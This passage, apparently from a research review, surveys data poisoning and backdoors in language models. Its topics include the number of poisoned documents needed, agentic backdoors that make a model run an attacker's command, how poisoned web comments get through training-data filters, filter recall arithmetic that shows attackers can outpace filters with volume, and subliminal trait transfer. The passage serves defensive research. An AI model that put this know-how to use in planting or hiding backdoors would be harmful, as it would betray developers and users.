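### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

A constant poison count seems to conflict with the lethal dose N/n. One interpretation that reconciles them, though these experiments don't establish it, is that n should be calculated for inputs that contain the trigger. Clean data never includes the trigger, so, as with the stickered apples, no amount of it can show the right answer for those inputs. If the learner has no other grounds for an answer, n is infinite and N/n is zero for every N. The attacker then needs only as many poisoned examples as the training procedure takes to learn a new association, and adding a billion clean documents on other subjects need not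 change that number.

Some theorems about simpler models fit this reading. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) considers classifiers with at least one feature that the true rule does not use. An attacker can make that feature the trigger, and a classifier can then fit both the clean data and the poison perfectly. On the order of (d + log(1/δ)) / ε poisoned examples suffice, where d is the VC dimension, ε is the error the attacker will accept on triggered inputs, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that for some simple models a single poisoned example can be enough. It also notes that a weakness of earlier guarantees based on a constant number of examples is that the constant can be very large.

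In real models, clean data can affect whether poison works, because models extend what they learn to unfamiliar inputs. A model trained only on sensible text will tend to continue sensibly after a string it has never seen. The poison has to overcome that tendency, and when there is barely enough poison to do so, extra clean data can weaken the attack. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found this effect in models that learn to match images with captions. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and three million examples. With 75, it worked in datasets of up to about a million examples but weakened at two and three million.

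Adding clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request for a list contained a particular user name, the trigger, but the lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data like this, but the fine-tuned copy never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or none. With these lists added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger name appeared and never when it did not.

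Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The trigger name and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so training can attribute the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Ordinary lists show that the task occurs without the trait, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a small statistical model. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears on triggered inputs is

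L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The number q runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, while a and c describe how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned lists give L ≈ 3% alone and 76% alongside 100,000 clean ones. As the clean data grows without limit, L approaches 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which for a given c depends only on the number of poisoned examples, n_p.

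This sketch of a mechanism misses some of what happened in the experiments. The effect weakened again when the poison rate was so low that the average batch held fewer than one poisoned example. The model also needed a minimum number of poisoned lists to learn the trait, about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones.

### When the poison rate matters

Poison meant to change a model's behaviour in general has no trigger to set it apart, so it competes with clean examples of the same behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such a case while studying poison that survives filtering. They fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday requests, written by another model instructed to favour a particular person, country or religion. Although explicit references to the favourite had been removed, the fine-tuned models still named it when asked about their preferences.

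In one series of runs with Google's Gemma-3, Draganov and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset separately. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Both are 40% poison, so the effect depended on the rate rather than the count. It also depended on the kind of example. When all 5,000 examples were poisoned, training on answers to open-ended requests made the model name the favourite more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for answers to moderately open-ended requests. These poisoning rates are far higher than an outsider could achieve in pretraining data, and the runs do not show how a few hundred documents among billions would affect a general sentiment.

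Clarke and colleagues collect further cases in which clean data counteracts the poison. In one earlier study of traits passed on through unrelated data, replacing a quarter of the examples with ones from an unbiased model nearly eliminated the effect. In another, attackers poisoned the human ratings used to teach a model which answers people prefer. Their backdoor, meant to work on any request, failed when they controlled less than about 5% of the ratings. That backdoor used a trigger, so having a trigger does not guarantee that a small, fixed number of poisoned examples will be enough.

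A model's general quality is another diffuse property. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was close to C·ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length. This surprised them, because in a standard smooth model of training, small amounts of poison do damage proportional to ε², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. They trace the discrepancy to rare but influential examples, which a learner cannot discard as suspicious without also losing useful information.

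These runs compared poisoned and clean models trained on equal amounts of text, so doubling the poison rate also doubled the number of poisoned examples. We cannot tell from this experiment alone which of the two matters. The theory and the floor η / (1 − η) are both expressed in terms of the rate because, when the harm is an average over all clean text, every clean example helps to counteract it.

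### Harder behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied one with more serious consequences, in which a software agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each model into an agent with clean post-training. They counted the attack as successful on a request if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

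When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests in the 4-billion-parameter model with the more effective of two kinds of trigger. With 250 documents it succeeded on none, at any of the three sizes. Between those extremes the results were erratic:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
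| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

All the figures in the table are for the less effective trigger, and each comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal between 2,500 and 50,000 documents in the largest model to chance. Poisoning with 250 documents failed at every model size. The documents may have been too few to teach the behaviour, or they may have taught it and post-training then removed it. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but together they show that 250 documents are not always enough. Placing even that many can take a lot of work. *Pretraining Data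 Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to post on 100,000 to a million web pages to get 250 documents into a final dataset.

The largest models in these pretraining experiments have 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. Larger models normally train on more clean text, which might weaken the poison, but they also tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues saw no net effect of size up to 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues gave three models the same 100 billion tokens and the same 0.1% of poison, and saw vulnerability rise with size. The more effective trigger worked on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect the danger at commercial scale to be at least as severe, but say confirming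 it would take more computing power than they had.

It remains unknown whether 250 documents in the pretraining data would plant even the gibberish backdoor in a frontier model. The fine-tuning results for GPT-3.5-turbo do not answer this question, because OpenAI has not published that model's size and the poison was added only after pretraining.

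## Can a model be more reliable than the data it learned from?

Although a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of clean ones can plant a backdoor in a model, a model trained on data with a fifth of its labels wrong may still get almost every answer right. This tolerance of wrong labels is the strongest evidence against the claim that a model is at most as reliable as its data.

### Random label errors

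In 1988 the computer scientists Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed a simple kind of noisy data, in which every input is genuine but each label is flipped independently with probability η. They proved that for any η below one half, a learner with enough examples can get arbitrarily close to the true rule.

Diochnos gives the short calculation behind this result. Take a candidate rule that is wrong on a share R of clean inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label if the label is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − R). Together these come to

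η + R(1 − 2η).

With η at 20%, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels. A rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs disagrees with 26%, and one that is wrong on 30% disagrees with 38%. The noise raises all three rates but leaves their order unchanged, so error minimisation still picks the right rule. The learner can also estimate the noise rate, because the best rule's share of disagreements is close to η. At η = ½ the factor 1 − 2η is zero, so every rule disagrees with half the labels and the learner cannot tell from the data which is true.

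Learning from noisier data takes more examples. The number that Angluin and Laird's proof requires grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. With 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the proof requires about 5,900 examples at a noise rate of 20%, 53,000 at 40% and 5.3 million at 49%.

### Eleven sources and five questions

The same reasoning applies to a simple majority vote. Suppose eleven sources each answer the same five yes-or-no questions, and 20% of the 55 answers are wrong. A learner adopts the majority answer to each question.

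If each source has a 20% chance of being wrong on each question and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when six or more sources are wrong about the same question. That happens about 1.2% of the time, so the majority gets all five questions right about 94% of the time.

Now suppose that all eleven wrong answers fall on one question. The majority is right about the other four and always wrong about that one. The overall error rate is still 20%, so anyone who knew only that figure could not tell the two cases apart. An adversary could control the question with just six wrong answers, or 11% of all the answers.

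Real sources usually fall between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the effective number of sources. If the errors of n sources have a correlation γ between each pair, their vote share is only as steady as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent sources. With γ = 0.1, eleven sources count as 5.5, and a thousand count as about ten. The vote still settles on the truth as sources are added, provided the shared influence never makes a typical source more likely to be wrong than right. When it does, adding sources only makes the wrong answer more certain. Language models often share mistakes in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

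### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Learning to predict text has an effect similar to holding a vote among the people who wrote it. A model that learns from the games of many chess players gives each possible move roughly the probability with which those players would choose it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this fact to explain how a model can outperform every person whose data it learned from, which they call transcendence.

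Whether a model outperforms its teachers, the players whose games it learned from, depends on how it turns probabilities into moves. If it picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, its results match its teachers' average, which can't exceed the best of them. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the model favour its most probable move more strongly. Suppose 60% of players would find the winning move in a position and the rest would make different blunders. The model plays the winning move 60% of the time at temperature 1, and almost always near temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, a low temperature lets a model beat a single teacher who makes random mistakes, and that it can also beat a group of teachers who are each expert in a different area and guess at random elsewhere.

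To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each model learned only from players rated up to a set limit, either 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text listed the moves but didn't show the board or state the rules. The researchers then rated the models through games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if a model failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

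At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They did not outperform those players at temperature 1. For the 1000 model, the low temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

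The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes slips. A vote cannot recover a good move that hardly anyone in the data would play. In support, they found that moves in common positions were less varied in the 1500 dataset than in the other two. They measured this variety but did not manipulate it, so their evidence is a pattern across three datasets. They also caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

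A low temperature does not correct errors that the teachers share. If 60% of players make the same blunder in a position, a model that always picks the most common move will make it every time, and so do worse there than an average player.

### Selecting and combining sources

Voting is only one way for a model to surpass its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it "skill denoising" in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from "skill selection", in which the model learns which source to follow on each subject, and "skill generalization", in which it combines facts that no single source had put together. They tested all three with a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with a flawed or partial copy of the network, wrote the training texts.

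In the voting test, each expert had 20% of the facts right and random errors in place of the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, though roughly four out of five statements in its training data were false. The limit of one half applies to questions with two possible answers. When a question has many possible wrong answers, independent errors are spread among them, so the right answer can be the most common one without having a majority.

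Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, but only if people write more about the things they know. A lawyer comments on the law more often than a cryptographer does, so the legal text in a dataset comes mostly from people who understand it. In the simulation, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept closely to their specialities. An adversary has an incentive to violate this condition by writing most about the subject on which it wants to mislead.

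The third test asked questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, such as naming the capital of the country where a person was born when one expert knew the country and another knew its capital. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing shortcut, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. This shows that a model can answer questions that none of its sources could answer alone, but the experts made no false statements, so the test doesn't show that a model can overcome its sources' errors.

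### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The contrast between independent and coordinated errors also appears when the training data contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions for a given type of problem.

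Krestnikov compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50%. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% against random errors but 49% against the consistent false rule, so in the second case it did not favor the correct solution. Models with up to three billion parameters gave similar results, about 55% for random errors and 50% for the false rule.

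The advantage of nine percentage points is modest, and the smaller models in this series did not have it. But a user normally sees only the model's most probable answer, and the correct answer is also more likely to rank first when the wrong answers are scattered. When the 86-million-parameter models had to solve problems themselves, those trained with random errors got 53% right, compared with 36% for those trained with the false rule.

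For consistent errors, how often each answer appeared in the data mattered most. In a separate measure that compared solutions in pairs, models preferred the false solution 72% of the time when false solutions made up 60% of the data, and 90% of the time when they made up 80%. Krestnikov had suspected that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress than a collection of unrelated mistakes, but the two experiments meant to show this did not support it. Models did slightly prefer the correct answers to those from one false rule of a different design, so it is unclear which kinds of consistent error models fail to filter out.

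Models tolerate plain gibberish even more easily. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, on web text mixed with random tokens. When these tokens made up 20% of the data, the model's loss on clean text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by only about 1%, and average accuracy on four classification tasks hardly changed. A more concentrated form of gibberish raised the loss less but lowered accuracy by over a percentage point in one set of tests, so a small change in loss does not guarantee that every skill is intact.

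Gibberish is harmless for a different reason than scattered wrong answers. Random tokens almost never occur in the same contexts as real sentences, so what the model learns about them barely affects how it continues real text.

### Toxic text that made detoxification easier

Some undesirable data can even improve the finished model. Developers often remove abusive text before pretraining because they reasonably assume that a model trained on abuse will produce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether removing this text is still the best policy if the model will be detoxified afterwards.

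They pretrained a series of models using Olmo-1B, an open design with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text from the message board 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the amount of toxic text from 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each level. They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two standard test sets, and an automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They also measured prediction loss on ordinary web text to see whether detoxification damaged the models' general ability.

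Before detoxification, more toxic training data generally led to more toxic output, in line with the simple argument, but afterwards the order reversed. The most effective method was activation steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. Li and colleagues also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on Toxigen, one of the two test sets, where lower is better.

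| Treatment | Toxicity, clean pretraining | Toxicity, 10% toxic pretraining | Loss, clean pretraining | Loss, 10% toxic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
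| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Toxic pretraining helped a lot with steering but only a little with supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering nearly eliminated the toxic-trained model's toxicity but noticeably worsened its predictions. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean-trained one, because their losses are about equal. Toxicity was 8.2 for the toxic-trained model and 19.8 for the clean-trained one. Steering worked best with about 10% toxic data in pretraining. With more than that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean-trained model.

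Li and colleagues think that when a model has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. They think more toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct direction in the model's internal activity. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that read this activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately after the model was pretrained on such text.

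This result does not show that a model can withstand an adversary who poisons its training data. The users of 4chan did not write their posts to resist detoxification, and toxicity appears in a model's ordinary output, where anyone can measure it. The developers also knew what they wanted to remove and had texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Premise 1 of the original argument excludes outside information like those labels. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists cannot collect labelled examples of it, and so has no obvious direction to steer away from. Li and colleagues tested the models against an attack that searches for prompts that elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the toxic-trained model and 46% on the clean one. But that attack changes the input to a finished model, not the data used to train it.

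### Who chooses where the errors fall

Deliberate errors can be harmless if the adversary cannot choose which examples are open to corruption. Diochnos presents a theorem by Robert Sloan about an adversary who can change labels only on randomly selected examples, but can decide whether to change each one. A learner can withstand any rate below one half, and the number of examples that suffices for random flips is also enough here. To see why, imagine that the adversary first flips every label it can, which is equivalent to random flips, and then restores some. Each restored label removes one contradiction from the true rule and at most one from any other rule, so the true rule still has the fewest contradictions.

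The result is very different if the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, as under nasty noise. It can then give error minimisation a 10% error rate by flipping just over half the labels of a few fruit varieties that make up 10% of the photographs, which is little more than 5% of all the labels. If 40% of the labels were flipped at random instead, the learner would still recover the true rule with enough photographs. Under malicious noise the examples are also picked at random, but the adversary still forces a minimum error because it can replace the photograph as well as the label.

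Independent errors can be corrected only if other sources give the right answer. If only one of the eleven sources answers a question, the learner inherits that source's 20% chance of error, even if the source is honest. Coordinated errors can also be corrected, since seven sources that answer correctly outvote four that collude. A model can therefore be more reliable than its data where errors are independent and other data contradict them. Where errors are coordinated and nothing contradicts them, the model cannot recover the right answer from the data, and an adversary can create this situation by choosing a trigger that never occurs in clean text.

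## Can filtering remove the poison before training?

If clean data can't counteract the poison, a developer can try to find and delete the poisoned examples before training. Developers already remove things like spam and duplicates from their data, so one more check might add little work, but the poisoned examples are hard to identify.

### A trigger looks like any other feature

Many filters search for outliers, examples that don't fit the general pattern of the data. Statisticians can find outliers reliably when they know roughly what clean data looks like, for instance that people's heights follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without such a description, no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature, because both are patterns that go together with a label.

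They illustrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in the training data and left the labels alone. Models trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. Yet each poisoned picture is correctly labelled, and a cat in a hat is unusual but plausible. A filter that removed these pictures would probably remove genuine photographs of cats in hats too.

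An attacker may not need to touch the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball", which is one of ImageNet's classes. Deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. By most definitions these are backdoors, but they come from unpoisoned photographs that the developer wants to keep.

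The stickered apples raise the same problem, since one shop's clean photographs can be identical to another's poisoned ones. No filter that uses only the photographs can keep the stickered ones in one collection and delete them in the other, so every filter must rely on an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sorted existing defences by their assumptions and gave a way around each.

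| Assumption | How a defence uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples produce different activity inside a trained network | It removes examples whose activity is an outlier | An attacker who knows about the defence designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | It searches for patterns of that form | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
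| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | It removes examples that don't help | Correctly labelled poison also teaches the model something true |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | It limits the influence of any small group of examples | Many useful features are rare, so the defence tolerates little poison or loses accuracy |

Defences that rely on common features don't try to find the poison. They include certified defences, which are training methods with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction.

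Khaddaj and colleagues instead assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They defined a feature's strength as how much more firmly a model gives the listed label to examples with that feature when one more such example is added to its training data. Another photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while another photograph with grass in it changes almost nothing. To measure strength directly, the researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their filter uses a cheaper approximation to find the examples with the strongest feature, then deletes them. It worked against a range of standard attacks.

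A backdoor that a model learns from only a few examples is strong by this definition, so an efficient attack is easier to detect. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there is no reason to filter out the planted one first. But a developer does have a reason if the model needs the natural feature. The developer needs information from outside the data to know to keep the tennis balls and remove the red squares.

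### What a web-text pipeline removes

Filters for language model training data work on text from the open web, where many people can add material. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter such data by editing Wikipedia or by buying expired web addresses that a dataset still listed. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection for training language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines ordinary websites, where strangers can post text in the comments. It estimates the chance that such text reaches the final dataset by dividing the process into three stages.

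The page must first have a comment section. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training collections, and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The comment must then remain after software reduces the page to plain text. The researchers worked on saved copies to avoid harming real sites, and replaced existing comments with poisoned ones that averaged 37.5 words. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

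Finally, the page must pass Dolma 3's text filters. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages with comments. A language check let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of what was left. In total, 5.5% of the pages with comments passed all three.

The chance of getting through all three stages is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The study's detailed results also give 0.13%, although its introduction gives 0.15%.

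This small number makes the filters look more effective against poison than they are. The 3.4% reflects how few pages have comments, which isn't a defence. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the dataset is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The filters also reject most pages whether or not they contain poison. With the original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% after the swap, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. So filtering greatly reduced the number of poisoned pages but did little to reduce their share among the pages with comments. When the researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters, survival did not improve significantly. That makes sense if the filters' results depend mainly on the rest of the page.

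Text extraction happens to block poisoned advertisements. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because a browser loads an advertisement's contents separately from the page.

Some developers go further and have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. The researchers tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite more than 250 documents for each of four kinds of poison. The table shows how often the harmful part remained.

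| Aim of the poison | Part that the researchers looked for | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier instructions after a trigger | Repeated text | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Favouring one company or product over a rival | The favourable claim | 65.3% |

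Rewriting removes strings that no ordinary writer would produce, so it should work well against a crude gibberish backdoor. But because it is meant to preserve meaning, it would also preserve a false claim written in fluent prose. With the harmful requests, rewriting usually removed the trigger but kept the answers. A model trained on that text might still learn bad behavior, but the behavior would be less likely to stay hidden until a trigger appeared.

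All these figures come from one set of filters, and large companies may collect and select text differently. Counting comment sections may overestimate how many pages an attacker could use, because some sites block automated posts in ways that don't show up in a saved page.

### How much poison a filter has to catch

A filter's recall is the share of the poison it catches. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as they were in the gibberish experiments, and that an attacker gets 10,000 into the raw data. To prevent the backdoor, the filter has to catch more than 9,750 of them, a recall above 97.5%. In general, if an attacker submits M documents and needs k to get through, recall must exceed 1 − k/M. For k = 250, this threshold is 75% when the attacker submits 1,000 documents and 99.75% when the attacker submits 100,000.

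An attacker can therefore counter a better filter by sending more poison, as long as posting is cheap and the extra volume doesn't give the attack away. The comment pipeline removed about 96% of the poisoned comments. At that rate, about 400 out of 10,000 would remain, compared with 250 at 97.5%. A weaker filter is more useful when the poison's effect depends on its share of the data, because catching half of the poison roughly halves that share.

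Filters also delete clean text. If 10,000 documents in a collection of a billion are poisoned, a filter that catches 99% of the poison but wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents will delete 9,900 poisoned documents and about ten million clean ones. Only about one in a thousand deleted documents would be poisoned. A developer with plenty of text might accept the loss, but nobody could check ten million documents by hand to recover the clean ones. If the filter favours typical text, the loss also falls mostly on rare subjects, where the model already has few examples.

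### Removing a known subject

Filtering works much better when the developer knows what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models without knowledge related to biological weapons. The text they removed was genuine science, not poison. They were concerned with open models, which anyone can download and retrain, because users can easily undo safeguards added after pretraining.

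The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A first filter flagged the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list that another language model had compiled from papers on the subject. A second filter, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then clear the harmless ones. The stricter version skipped the second filter and deleted every flagged document. The milder version used the second filter only in the last phase of pretraining, where it cut the share of deleted documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. The second filter used 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

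The researchers tested the models' knowledge with harmless questions about related biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred. Filtering did not help when the researchers supplied the missing facts along with the question, because the models could still use them.

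O'Brien and colleagues also tried deliberate poisoning. They had a language model write false versions of the biology papers and added them to the training data, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers still taught the models to exploit clues in the questions, and that separately invented errors did not form a coherent false belief. In Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, too, scattered errors misled models less than errors that followed a single consistent rule.

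Deleting whole documents can discard useful text, since a page may contain only one sentence on the unwanted subject. Yet models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

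They labelled tokens using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, picking out the features related to medicine. They then used these labels to train a smaller classifier that needed less compute, and it marked the medical tokens in the whole dataset. In one version, the model could still read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced the marked tokens with a blank placeholder.

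With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents instead raised that fraction to about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology and showed no visible loss in other subjects. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

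Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most damage. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly medical. This raises recall, but the model loses some of its other knowledge. Larger models are better at making up that loss from the remaining text. But they warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

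With a backdoor, those few examples may be the whole attack. Medical knowledge, by contrast, is spread over a vast number of pages, so a model that sees only a small fraction of them learns little medicine. Both studies also began with a subject the developer could name and examples of it. A developer who suspects poison but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour has neither.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. This would explain why the models pretrained on some 4chan text were easier to detoxify. A backdoor also comes from a small part of the data, so filtering should prevent it if someone can recognise that part.

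### Poison that looks innocent

Sometimes the text contains nothing for a filter to recognise. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student often named the same animal as its favourite. They called this subliminal learning. The German-speaking model that passed its habit to a copy of itself through number lists was a variation on this experiment.

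*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as shifting its internal activity in a fixed direction, called a steering vector. That vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which digits the model picks, for no reason a human reader could see. A student that learns to imitate those digits ends up with a similar vector, and so comes to love cats too. When Blank and colleagues added the student's vector to an untrained model, that model started to favour cats. Undoing the change along this vector inside the student removed more than half of the effect. Other kinds of model represent cats differently, which would explain why the trait seldom passes from one kind to another.

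How much this matters for poisoning depends partly on how developers fine-tune. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original numbers alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of numbers, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA,

where A and B are much smaller tables, r is the rank, which sets their size, and α sets the strength of the addition. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

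In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from low-rank training (LoRA). In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the standing instructions sent with each request. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

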